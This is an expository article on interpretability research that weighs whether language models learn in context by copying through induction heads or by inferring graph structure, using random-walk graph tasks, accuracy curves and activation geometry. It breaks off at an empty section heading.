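# Copying or inferring structure: what activation patching and steering show about in-context learning

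## The two accounts and the graph task used to test them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, and they stay the same while people use it. A trained model can still get better at a task by using material in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after seeing a few English words with their French translations, it will translate the next English word, and after seeing an arbitrary list once, it will repeat the list.

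Researchers disagree about how models learn in context. On the copying account, the model recalls what followed the same word earlier in the prompt and predicts it again. On the structure account, the model infers what kind of source produced the whole prompt and predicts from that. Similarly, a passenger on an unfamiliar metro can guess the next stop by remembering what came after this one last time or by working out the map of the line. Both methods usually give the same answer, so her guesses alone reveal little about which one she used.

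### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Most of this research relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and from then on every position in the text carries one such vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back in, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. An activation is any vector the model computes along the way.

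Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, reads from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. Where a head attends is separate from what information it moves, and both matter below. The rest of the layer processes each position separately.

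After its last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one, so raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and all others less likely. Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in most of the graph experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

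### Copying: the induction circuit

The copying account has a known piece of machinery behind it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of attention heads in different layers that together complete repeated patterns: if B followed A before, predict B after A. Take the sequence

apple bird milk bird car bird

and ask what comes next. The induction circuit works like this:

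1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies over information about the word there. The residual stream at "milk" now holds "milk" plus a trace of "bird". So does the stream at "car".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "bird" matches the current word against those traces. Its attention lands on "milk" and "car", the two positions that came straight after a "bird".
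3. The induction head reads the words at those positions and writes to the final position in a form that raises the logits of "milk" and "car".

The circuit needs two layers because the induction head can only match information written by a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues find induction heads in two-layer models but none in one-layer models. They identify these heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that is repeated. A head counts if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and its output raises the logit of that following token. Random tokens contain no familiar phrases, so success on them shows that the head is applying a general rule rather than recalling memorised word pairs.

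A large model has more than one such head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, tested on sequences of 128 tokens. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

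Written as a predictor, the copying account is a matter of counting. For the current word *a* and a candidate *b*:

$$\text{copy}(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{earlier visits to } a \text{ followed by } b}{\text{all earlier visits to } a}$$

In the example, "bird" has two earlier visits, one followed by "milk" and one by "car". "Milk" and "car" each get probability 1/2, and every other word gets 0, including "apple", which came immediately before "bird" at the start. The formula is an idealisation. A real induction head raises logits rather than setting probabilities, its attention need not spread evenly over the earlier visits, and the rest of the model also adds to the logits.

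Olsson and colleagues claim that these heads do more than repeat text literally. They hypothesize that similar circuits do a "fuzzy" version, in which the earlier word only has to resemble the current one, and that such circuits account for most in-context learning in large models. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but correlational for the claim about large models.

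The answer also depends on the measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues track how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many others use few-shot prompts, which give several worked examples of one task and then a new case. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares both measures in three models and finds that disabling induction heads hurts the gain on later tokens more, while disabling a different group of heads hurts few-shot performance more. Evidence for copying on one measure therefore may not apply to the other.

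### Structure: inference about the source

Literal copying gives the wrong answer on some very simple prompts. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". Copying a word that followed "was" earlier would produce "German" or "Indian". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gives the highest probability to "Polish", which is not in the prompt.

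Xie and colleagues explain this as Bayesian inference. The model has, in effect, a range of possible sources for a text. The prompt makes some of them more credible and others less, which yields a posterior, a probability for each source given the prompt. The prediction is then an average over sources, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{source}} p(\text{next} \mid \text{source}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt})$$

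Xie and colleagues call a source a "concept" and write the sum as an integral. Here the most probable source is something like "short biographies, which give a name and then a nationality". The model then uses what it learned about Marie Curie in training to give her nationality.

Their proof assumes that a single concept, drawn at random, governs each training document. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the opening sentences. When the model is given a prompt with *n* examples from one concept, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one is proportional to exp(*n·r*), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example, a measure of how much better or worse the rival fits. If *r* settles below zero, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the true concept comes to dominate the prediction.

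For *r* to settle below zero, each example in the prompt must distinguish the concepts by more than the error introduced by the prompt's format. This format is unusual compared with training text. A biography, for instance, would not go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the true concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the training data. It describes what an ideal predictor would do but does not identify which parts of a network do it. On a small synthetic dataset, Xie and colleagues saw in-context learning in both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, so at least in that setting the ability does not depend on induction heads. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025)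 extends the Bayesian formulation from toy settings to large models.

One point is easy to miss here. "Bayesian" does not by itself mean "structural". Suppose the possible sources are simply tables of transition probabilities, with a separate row for each word and nothing connecting the rows. A textbook calculation (it assumes what statisticians call a symmetric Dirichlet prior on each row) then gives candidate *b* after word *a* the probability

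$$\frac{n_{ab} + \alpha}{n_a + K\alpha}$$

where *n<sub>ab</sub>* is the number of times *b* has followed *a*, *n<sub>a</sub>* the number of earlier visits to *a*, *K* the number of words and *α* a small constant. This is the copying predictor with a little smoothing. To say anything different from the copying account, the structure account needs sources in which the transitions hang together, so that evidence about one of them bears on the others. A map has that property.

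### The graph tracing task

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), built a task around such a map. They place unrelated words at random on a grid and connect each word to its horizontal and vertical neighbours. A random walk moves between neighbouring words, and the prompt lists the words it visits. The model has to predict a valid next step.

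Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, gives the exact settings for the 4×4 version. There are 16 words, each a single token. At every step the walk moves to one of the current word's neighbours with equal probability, and it runs for 1,400 tokens. One possible arrangement is:

```
apple   bird   car     mango
house   milk   sand    opera
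box     plane  sun     egg
code    rock   phone   math
```

This graph has 24 edges. Corner words have two neighbours, other words on the rim have three, and the four middle words have four each. Ordinary text doesn't connect "bird" to "milk" in this way, so anything the model learns about the layout must come from the prompt.

Park and colleagues measure accuracy as the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours of the current word:

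$$\text{accuracy}_t = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{neighbours of } w_t} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

If the walk is at "bird" and the model gives "milk" a probability of 0.5, "car" 0.3 and "phone" 0.2, accuracy at that step is 0.8. A model that had learned only which 16 words occur, and spread its probability evenly over them, would average about 0.20.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ring that later experiments use alongside the grid. It has 16 words and 16 edges, with two neighbours per word, and walks on it are generated in the same way as on the grid. Spreading probability evenly over all 16 words scores 0.125. Park and colleagues had also used rings, but theirs had 7, 10 and 50 words and were presented as random pairs of neighbours, not as walks.

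A model can score well on this task without inferring a map. As Arditi points out, a walk only moves along edges, so whatever followed "bird" earlier in the prompt must be a neighbour of "bird". Every successor that an induction circuit copies is therefore a valid answer, and the copying predictor scores a perfect 1 from the first time the walk returns to a word.

After the short sequence above, apple bird milk bird car bird, copying gives "milk" and "car" a probability of 1/2 each, while a model that had the full grid would give "apple", "milk" and "car" 1/3 each. Both predictions have an accuracy of 1, because accuracy is the total probability on neighbours, however it is divided among them. The difference between the predictions shrinks on a long walk. In 1,400 tokens, the walk visits "bird" about 88 times and goes on to each of its three neighbours about 29 times, so the copying predictor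 also ends up close to 1/3 each.

### Withholding an edge

To pull the accounts apart, one can leave something out of the walk that a map would restore. Close the edge between "bird" and "milk", so that the walk never crosses it in either direction, and keep the other 23 edges open. End the walk on "bird". (The numbers in what follows are worked out from the definitions above; they are not experimental results.)

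The copying predictor assigns a probability of about 1/2 each to "apple" and "car" and exactly 0 to "milk". It also assigns 0 to "box", "opera" and "sun", which, like "milk", are three steps from "bird" along the open edges.

Now suppose a model's possible sources are every placement of the 16 words on a complete 4×4 grid. Only one such grid contains all 23 open edges, and in that grid "milk" is next to "bird". The model therefore gives "milk" a probability of 1/3 after "bird", although the prompt never shows that step. The prompt must also omit the step from "milk" to "bird". Otherwise, a copying rule that also used the words seen just *before* "bird" could find "milk" without any map.

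The structure account does not, however, require the model to give "milk" any support, because a long walk that never crosses an edge is evidence that the edge does not exist. Over 1,400 tokens, the walk would leave "bird" about 61 times and "milk" about 91 times without crossing between them. This record is about 10<sup>22</sup> times more likely on a grid missing that one edge than on the complete grid. If the model's range of possible sources includes grids with missing edges, good Bayesian inference will drop "milk" just as copying does. The test distinguishes the accounts better when the walk has revealed most of the grid but visited "bird" only a few times. After three visits, the absence of "milk" is still (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.3, times as likely with the edge as without it.

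A positive result would also be ambiguous, because fuzzy copying might produce it. "House" and "bird" are not neighbours, but both are next to "apple". If the activations for "bird" and "house" become similar over the walk, an induction head at "bird" might partly match earlier visits to "house" and copy "milk", which did follow "house". If the model gave "milk" more probability than "box", "opera" or "sun", that would therefore rule out literal copying but would not yet establish that the model has a map.

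An ordinary 1,400-token walk crosses each edge about 58 times, so a full-length walk will not miss an edge by chance. Experimenters have to withhold the edge deliberately or use shorter walks. They can also compare two prompts, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues do. They call an edge held-out if it is missing in both directions from one particular prompt of the pair. The other prompt may well contain the edge, in which case the model could still be copying from that prompt.

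### Positions in between

Kowalyshyn and colleagues set up the two accounts as rivals but end with a dual-mechanism view, in which induction circuits and an inferred structure operate side by side. Since every head adds to the same residual stream, their contributions would combine in the logits. A neighbour missing from the prompt should then get some support, but less than a neighbour shown there many times.

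The model may also represent the structure in its activations without using it. Park and colleagues found that the activations for the 16 words come to mirror the layout of the grid. Arditi regards this as a side effect of the previous-token heads, which blend each word with a neighbour at every step of the walk. He also cites concurrent work by Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found that models encode the layout of such graphs but struggle to use it for spatial reasoning. On this view, finding a map in the activations reveals little about how the model chooses the next word. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

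Researchers make such changes in several ways. Ablation removes a head's output or one direction in activation space. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from a run on another prompt. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations. The table lists the results we would expect from these and the other methods under the plain form of each account. In the table, "copying" means literal copying.

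| Evidence | Copying account | Structure account |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the walk gets longer | Rises as more words have an earlier visit to copy from | Rises as the posterior settles on one graph |
| Geometry of the activations | Neighbours may lie close together as a side effect | Neighbours lie close together, and later layers use this |
| Ablation | Accuracy depends on previous-token and induction heads; losing the map-like directions does little harm | Accuracy depends on the map-like directions |
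| Activation patching | Transfers next words that the other prompt showed | Transfers the other prompt's graph, including edges that neither prompt showed |
| Steering | A fixed vector favours particular next words, and fails once the words change places | A fixed vector can favour one type of graph even after the words change places |
| Few-shot prompts | Answers come from the prompt | Answers can be correct and absent from the prompt |
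| Withheld edge | No support for the missing neighbour | Support is possible, above all when the prompt has few visits to the final word |

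## What the accuracy curves show

Both accounts predict that accuracy on the graph tracing task rises as the walk gets longer, but their predictions could still differ on how fast it rises and the shape of the curve. Park and colleagues examined the rate and shape for signs of something beyond copying.

### A slow phase, then a fast one

Park and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at increasing context lengths, on graphs that included a grid of 25 words and a ring of 50. Accuracy improves very slowly at first, then much more steeply past a certain length. To estimate this transition point, they plotted context length on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, fit the curve with two straight lines, and took the point where the lines meet.

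The same two phases appear on square grids, rings and hexagonal lattices of many sizes, and the transition comes later on larger graphs. On an *m* × *m* grid it follows a power law, meaning that it grows in proportion to *m* raised to a fixed power. (A power law in *m* is also a power law in the number of words, *m*², with half the exponent.)

Arditi's *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduces the rise on the 4×4 grid, with accuracy of about 0.90 after about 1,000 tokens. A separate replication by jackransome, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reports 89.4% on ten prompts of 1,500 tokens, against a chance level of 18.8%. That chance level weights the 16 words equally, while weighting them by how often a walk visits them gives the 0.20 mentioned earlier.

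Part of the slow phase may come from what the model learned in training. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the model first predicted the ordinary order of the week. Those predictions fell off quickly, then lingered at a low level while predictions that followed the scrambled ring took over. The Bayesian account can explain this as a strong prior that takes many examples to overturn, while the copying account can explain it by saying that the induction heads have to outweigh the rest of the model's support for more familiar continuations.

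### The memorisation baseline

To check whether copying could explain the curves, Park and colleagues worked out how fast a perfect copier would improve. Their "one-shot" memoriser scores 1 if the current word has appeared before and 0 if it hasn't. They assume that each word in the prompt is an independent draw from the *n* words of the graph. Each draw then misses the current word with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the chance that *l* words of context include it is

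$$p_{\text{seen}}(l) = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 16 words and a context of 50 tokens, this gives 0.96. Park and colleagues also consider a two-shot memoriser, which requires the word to have appeared twice before. They get its curve by subtracting the probability of exactly one earlier appearance from the one-shot formula. The table gives values calculated from the two formulas, with the one-shot value first in each cell.

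| Context length | 16 words | 25 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.48 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.02 |
| 50 tokens | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.26 |
| 100 tokens | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.60 |

Llama-3.1-8B learns far more slowly than either memoriser. On the 4×4 grid, its accuracy is still about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens, long after both memorisers would have reached 1. Its accuracy is also generally below theirs on hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 words. Park and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the curves and that a different process may be at work.

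The formula is only a rough guide because real walks double back. On the 4×4 grid, the third word of a walk matches the first a third of the time, while the formula gives a 12% chance of a repeat after two words. Later the formula overestimates repeats, since a walk can take a long time to return to a distant corner. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* avoids the formula's assumption by counting on the actual walks. It reruns the task on 3×3 and 4×4 grids with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and records how often the current word has already been followed by another word at least once or at least twice. It treats the resulting curves as a guide to when copying becomes possible, but says they are not upper bounds on graph learning.

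The prompts for the 50-word ring are random pairs rather than walks, so the word after each pair starts an unrelated one. Unless something in the prompt marks where each pair ends, the literal copying predictor would put nearly half its probability on words that are not neighbours, no matter how long the context is. A copier would need to keep track of the pairs to match the baseline.

### Imperfect copying

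The comparison rules out a copier that assigns probability 1 to its answer after one or two occurrences, but nobody has proposed that Llama-3.1-8B contains one. In a real induction circuit, one earlier occurrence may raise the right word's logit only slightly.

Small transformers trained from scratch show what softer copying looks like. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences from randomly chosen Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. The models learned to predict from the frequencies of token pairs in the prompt, which is what the copying predictor does. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that an induction circuit can also compute a smoothed version of those frequencies. For a chain of this kind, their formula for the probability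 of *b* after *a* comes to

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{c/K + w\,n_{ab} + m_b}{c + w\,n_a + m}$$

The counts *n<sub>ab</sub>* and *n<sub>a</sub>* are the same as in the copying predictor with smoothing, and *K* is the size of the vocabulary. The other terms describe two ways in which the circuit departs from strict counting:

- The head gives some attention to positions that don't match the current word. *m<sub>b</sub>* counts how often *b* has followed any other word, *m* is the total over all such positions, and *w* says how much more an exact match counts than a mismatch.
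- The head also gives some attention to a special token at the start of the sequence. This acts like *c* imaginary observations spread evenly over the vocabulary, so the prediction stays vague until real observations outnumber them.

D'Angelo and colleagues derived this for a simplified transformer and found the predicted attention patterns in trained ones. They did not test Llama-3.1-8B. The formula can still show what a hesitant copier's accuracy curve would look like. (The calculations in the rest of this passage are an illustration and do not come from any of these papers.) Ignore the mismatched positions, and suppose that the imaginary observations stand for the model's ordinary expectations about text, which almost never favour a graph neighbour. After *v* earlier visits to the current word, accuracy is then about

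$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{v}{v + C}, \qquad v \approx \frac{l}{n}, \qquad C = \frac{c}{w}$$

On a 16-word grid, 1,000 tokens contain about 62 visits to a typical word. Setting *C* to 7 gives the observed accuracy of 0.90 at that length. The same copier would score about 0.31 at 50 tokens, 0.47 at 100 and 0.78 at 400. It recalls only observed successors, yet it scores far below the memorisation baseline.

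The copier's curve also has a slow phase and a fast phase. On a logarithmic scale, *v*/(*v* + *C*) traces an S that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then level near 1. Two straight lines fitted to the first part of an S will meet at a corner, whether or not the model changes its method there. The S rises gradually, though, and takes 81 times as much context to go from 0.1 to 0.9. A much sharper climb would count against this copier, but not against one whose induction heads have a larger effect on the logits as sightings accumulate.

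Copying can just as easily produce the later transition on larger graphs. This copier reaches 0.5 when *v* equals *C*, which takes about *C* × *n* tokens of context. That length follows a power law, since it is proportional to the number of words, or to *m*² on an *m* × *m* grid. The perfect memoriser behaves similarly, reaching 0.9 after about 36 tokens with 16 words and 114 with 50. A power law therefore does not favour inference about the graph. An exponent in *m* clearly different from 2 would be more informative, because it would need further explanation.

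Park and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on bond percolation, an idea from physics. As links are added between unconnected points, a large connected cluster appears beyond a certain density. The language model's accuracy might rise sharply when the edges it has seen join up in the same way. The researchers call the analogy loose and say that a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by at least two orders of magnitude. The analogy also fits walks poorly, because the words a walk has visited are connected from the first step, so there are never separate clusters to join. The single cluster gains words as the walk reaches them, and a copier also depends on how many words the walk has reached.

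### Prompts that mix two graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues put two graphs in the same prompt to learn more from accuracy curves. Each prompt consists of 100-token segments, each a walk on either the 4×4 grid or the 16-word ring. The ring's share of the prompt, ρ, ranges from 0 (all grid) to 1 (all ring). In one condition the graphs share words, so a word can have different neighbours in the grid and ring segments. In another condition the graphs have separate vocabularies. For each mixture, the researchers track how accuracy on each graph changes with context length.

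They describe the curves with a model of belief, adapted from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In its basic form, for a single graph, the language model either relies on associations from training or has adopted the graph in the prompt. Accuracy after *N* tokens is

$$\hat p(N) = p_0 + (q - p_0)\,\sigma\!\left(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

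Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The starting accuracy *p*<sub>0</sub> comes from the first 100 tokens, and *q* is the accuracy once the model is using the graph. The prior log-odds, *b*, is negative if the model initially gives the graph a probability below one half. The evidence, γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>, grows with context but at a decreasing rate, because successive steps of a walk are correlated. When *b* and the evidence sum to zero, accuracy is halfway between *p*<sub>0</sub> and *q*.

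For mixed prompts, Kowalyshyn and colleagues let the prior depend on how complicated the graph is:

$$b_k = b_0 - \lambda L_k$$

*L<sub>k</sub>* is the description length of graph *k*, the number of bits it takes to write the graph down. They assign 96 bits to the grid and 64 to the ring, or four bits per edge. A positive λ means the model initially gives less weight to the graph with the longer description. They say a negative λ would have falsified their hypothesis.

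They compare two versions of this model using AIC and BIC, scores that improve with a closer fit and worsen with each extra parameter. One version has eight parameters: *b*<sub>0</sub>, λ, and separate values of γ, α and *q* for each graph. The other has five, the number left if both graphs share γ, α and *q*. The comparison can therefore show whether the graphs need separate evidence curves once their priors differ, but not whether belief explains the data better than copying does, because neither version is a copying model.

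Kowalyshyn and colleagues nevertheless take a bias that depends on the graph's topology as evidence against copying. On the face of it, a rule that looks up what followed the last word should not favor one type of graph over another.

### Copying can be sensitive to the graph too

That inference doesn't hold. A copying rule knows nothing about topology, but the counts it works from depend on the graph. (The calculations below use the definitions above and are not results that Kowalyshyn and colleagues report.)

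The grid transition comes later as the ring's share of the prompt, ρ, rises, because the grid evidence is more spread out. Any learner that needs a certain amount of grid evidence will show this shift, whether it copies or infers. If a model needs 400 tokens of grid walk before it predicts grid neighbours well, and learns nothing about the grid from ring segments, its transition comes at 400 tokens on a pure grid prompt. At ρ = 0.5 only half the tokens are grid tokens, so the transition comes at 800, and at ρ = 0.75 it comes at 1,600.

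The copying predictor can also favour the ring without any preference for simpler structures. Suppose a word has four neighbours on the grid and two on the ring, none of them shared, and appears equally often in both kinds of walk. Half of its earlier appearances are followed by one of the four grid neighbours, and half by one of the two ring neighbours. Copying therefore gives each grid neighbour a probability of 0.125 and each ring neighbour 0.25.

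Each graph's total is 0.5, but a score that counts only the model's top prediction would credit the ring every time. For this word, that holds whenever the ring has more than a third of the visits. A copier that must see each transition several times before it responds would also finish the ring first, because the ring has 32 transitions to learn (16 edges in two directions) and the grid has 48. Description length, at four bits per edge, is also proportional to the number of transitions.

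This makes λ impossible to interpret from two graphs. The equation for the prior contains *b*<sub>0</sub> and λ, and the data supply two biases, one for each graph. Solving for λ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{b_{\text{ring}} - b_{\text{grid}}}{96 - 64} = \frac{b_{\text{ring}} - b_{\text{grid}}}{32}$$

λ is the difference between the two biases in other units. It will be positive whenever the ring is easier for any reason, including that it has fewer neighbours per word. Grid and ring differ in other ways as well. A walk on the 16-word ring takes 120 steps on average to reach every word, for example, so a single 100-token segment will often miss some. With only two graphs, no fit can tell which of these differences is responsible.

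Kowalyshyn and colleagues also point out that, when the graphs share words, the fitted value of *b*<sub>0</sub> is −15.00, the lowest their search allowed. The best-fitting value would have been lower still, and they warn that this may have pulled λ and the gap between the two biases towards zero. The error could also go the other way, because a fit that cannot lower *b*<sub>0</sub> can instead raise λ to make both priors more sceptical, which widens the gap.

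Even a good sigmoid fit would not distinguish the belief model from the hesitant copier, because the copier's curve is also a sigmoid. Its formula, *v*/(*v* + *C*), equals σ(log *v* − log *C*), so the logarithm of the visit count *v* acts as the evidence and −log *C* acts as the prior. When α is close to 1, the evidence term in the belief model also grows almost logarithmically, and the two curves become hard to tell apart. Both that version of the belief model and an abrupt switch require a very negative *b*, so the value of *b* at the edge of the search range could indicate either one.

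### A comparison that would separate them

The candidate explanations have to include a smoothed copying predictor. One could fit its few parameters on pure grid and pure ring prompts, then freeze them and predict the model's full next-word probabilities on every mixed prompt. If the frozen copier correctly predicted both the timing of the transitions and the preference for the ring, a complexity prior would not be needed to explain them. If it failed, and a Bayesian predictor whose possible sources are whole graphs succeeded on the same prompts, the curves would be evidence that the model infers structure. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for transformers trained on sequences from known sources. It compares the transformer with the exact Bayesian prediction for a sequence of limited length, with simple counts, and with generic smoothing.

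The graphs also need to differ in complexity but not in the number of neighbours per word. One such pair would be a 4×4 grid whose opposite sides join up and a random network, with every word having four neighbours in both. Each graph has 32 edges, so at four bits per edge both would get a description length of 128 bits, even though only the wrapped grid follows a simple rule. A copier that treats each word's successors separately has the same number of transitions to learn in both, but a model biased towards simple structures should learn the wrapped grid sooner.

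## What the geometry of the activations shows

If a model has inferred a map, its activations must represent it. Park and colleagues found shapes that closely resemble the grid and the ring in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. The dispute is over what causes these shapes.

### Measuring a shape in 4,096 dimensions

At each position, Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Park and colleagues pick a layer, take the 50 most recent positions of the prompt, and average the vectors at all positions that hold the same word. This gives one class-mean activation per word, or 16 vectors for the 4×4 grid. Because a 50-step walk can easily miss a distant corner, they run a batch of prompts, one starting from each word, so that every word appears.

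To draw the 16 vectors on a page, they use principal component analysis (PCA), which first subtracts the average of all the vectors, removing anything the words have in common. The first component is then the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction at right angles to the earlier ones that captures most of the remaining variance (Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*). Dyer and Kording caution that the patterns such methods bring out can mislead, because the methods optimise particular statistical features of the data.

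Park and colleagues also compute a number that doesn't depend on a picture, the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the class-mean activation of word *i*, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours lie close together. It is also low when all the vectors are short, and it is zero when all the words have the same vector, which would be no map at all. Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore divide by the overall spread of the vectors:

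$$E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{edges } ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_i d_i\, \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of neighbours of word *i* and *h̄* is the average vector, weighted by those numbers. This version falls only if neighbours are close compared with words in general.

### What Park and colleagues found

With enough context, the first two components at layer 26 show the grid, or a ring when the words are arranged in one. Early layers still reflect the words' ordinary meanings. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" are close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. The shapes also appear in a smaller Llama model, an instruction-tuned one and two of Google's Gemma models, although in the smallest Llama the ring is in the second and third components. *Language Models Struggle to Use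 Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) also finds that activations match the underlying layout more closely as context grows, as measured by both Dirichlet energy and distance correlation.

The energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions. To rule out the trivial solution in which all the vectors merge, they repeat the analysis with centred and rescaled activations. The results are similar but noisier, especially for the rings.

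The geometry could settle before accuracy rises even on the copying account, so this order doesn't show that accuracy depends on the geometry. Previous-token heads can blend neighbouring words from the start of the walk, while an induction head needs earlier visits to copy from, and perhaps many of them before it outweighs the model's other predictions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has a world model only if researchers can recover a property of the world from its activations and those activations contribute causally to its predictions. The shape and timing of the geometry bear only on whether the property can be recovered.

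The scrambled days of the week give a further reason for caution. Earlier work had found that language models place the seven days on a circle in their usual order. Park and colleagues found that the first two components kept this circle, while the scrambled ring appeared in components 3 and 4, where the energy also fell. The model's predictions came to follow the scrambled ring, so the components with the most variance were not the ones that matched its output. A structure can therefore be prominent in a PCA plot without having much to do with the next word.

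### Why the plots look like maps

Park and colleagues explain the plots with a theorem. Suppose we assign each word a number, keeping the total size of the numbers fixed. The assignment with the lowest energy gives every word the same number. The second-lowest, orthogonal to the first, changes as gradually as possible from one side of the graph to the other, and the third does the same in another direction. Using the second and third assignments as coordinates places the graph on a plane, in a layout called its spectral embedding.

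The theorem requires the vectors to vary by at least certain fixed, unequal amounts in several independent directions, which prevents them from collapsing. When vectors that meet this requirement have the lowest possible energy, their principal components are exactly the second assignment, the third, and so on. PCA discards the constant assignment when it subtracts the average.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the principal components closely match the corresponding coordinates. A cosine of 1 between a component and its coordinate means they agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

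| Graph | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

The grid and hexagon figures come from the last layer, and the ring figures from layer 10, where the ring is visible. Park and colleagues take the match as support for their hypothesis that the model internally minimises energy to find the right structure. But the theorem shows only that minimising energy produces these components, and other processes that make neighbours similar might produce them too.

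### A map from one round of mixing

Arditi's *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler process of this kind, in which previous-token heads mix each word with the neighbour visited just before it. Averaged over many visits, the activation for "bird" becomes "bird" plus a blend of its neighbours "apple", "car" and "milk".

To test whether such neighbour mixing is enough to produce a grid, Arditi gives each of the 16 grid words a random vector of 4,096 numbers. PCA of these vectors shows a shapeless cloud. He then updates each vector once by adding the mean of its neighbours' vectors. PCA now shows a clear 4×4 grid, although the procedure does not search for structure or predict words.

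The energy of the 16-word ring can be computed exactly, which helps explain why this works. (The calculations here and in the rest of the discussion of mixing follow from the definitions above and are not published results.) Any assignment of numbers to the words on a ring is a sum of waves that go round it once, twice, and so on up to eight times. A wave that goes round *k* times has normalised energy 1 − *c<sub>k</sub>*, where *c<sub>k</sub>* = cos(2π*k*/16). The slowest wave has energy 0.08, and the fastest, in which neighbours always have opposite values, has energy 2. Independent random vectors contain all the waves in equal strength, and their normalised energy averages 16/15, or about 1.07.

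Adding the mean of the two neighbours multiplies each wave by 1 + *c<sub>k</sub>*. The slowest wave nearly doubles, and the fastest vanishes.

| Times round the ring | Multiplied by | Share of variance before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 13% | 37% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 13% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 13% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 to 8 | 0.62 or less | 47% | 5% |

The normalised energy after mixing is the average over the waves, weighted by their new variance:

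$$E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{15} (1 - c_k)(1 + c_k)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{15} (1 + c_k)^2} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40$$

PCA ranks directions by variance, so the first two components now capture the wave that completes one cycle around the ring, and plotting them gives a circle. These components are also the coordinates of the ring's spectral embedding. Mixing therefore predicts the same high cosines as energy minimisation, and we can't use either those cosines or a low energy to determine whether the model has inferred a map.

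### Evidence for mixing, and its gaps

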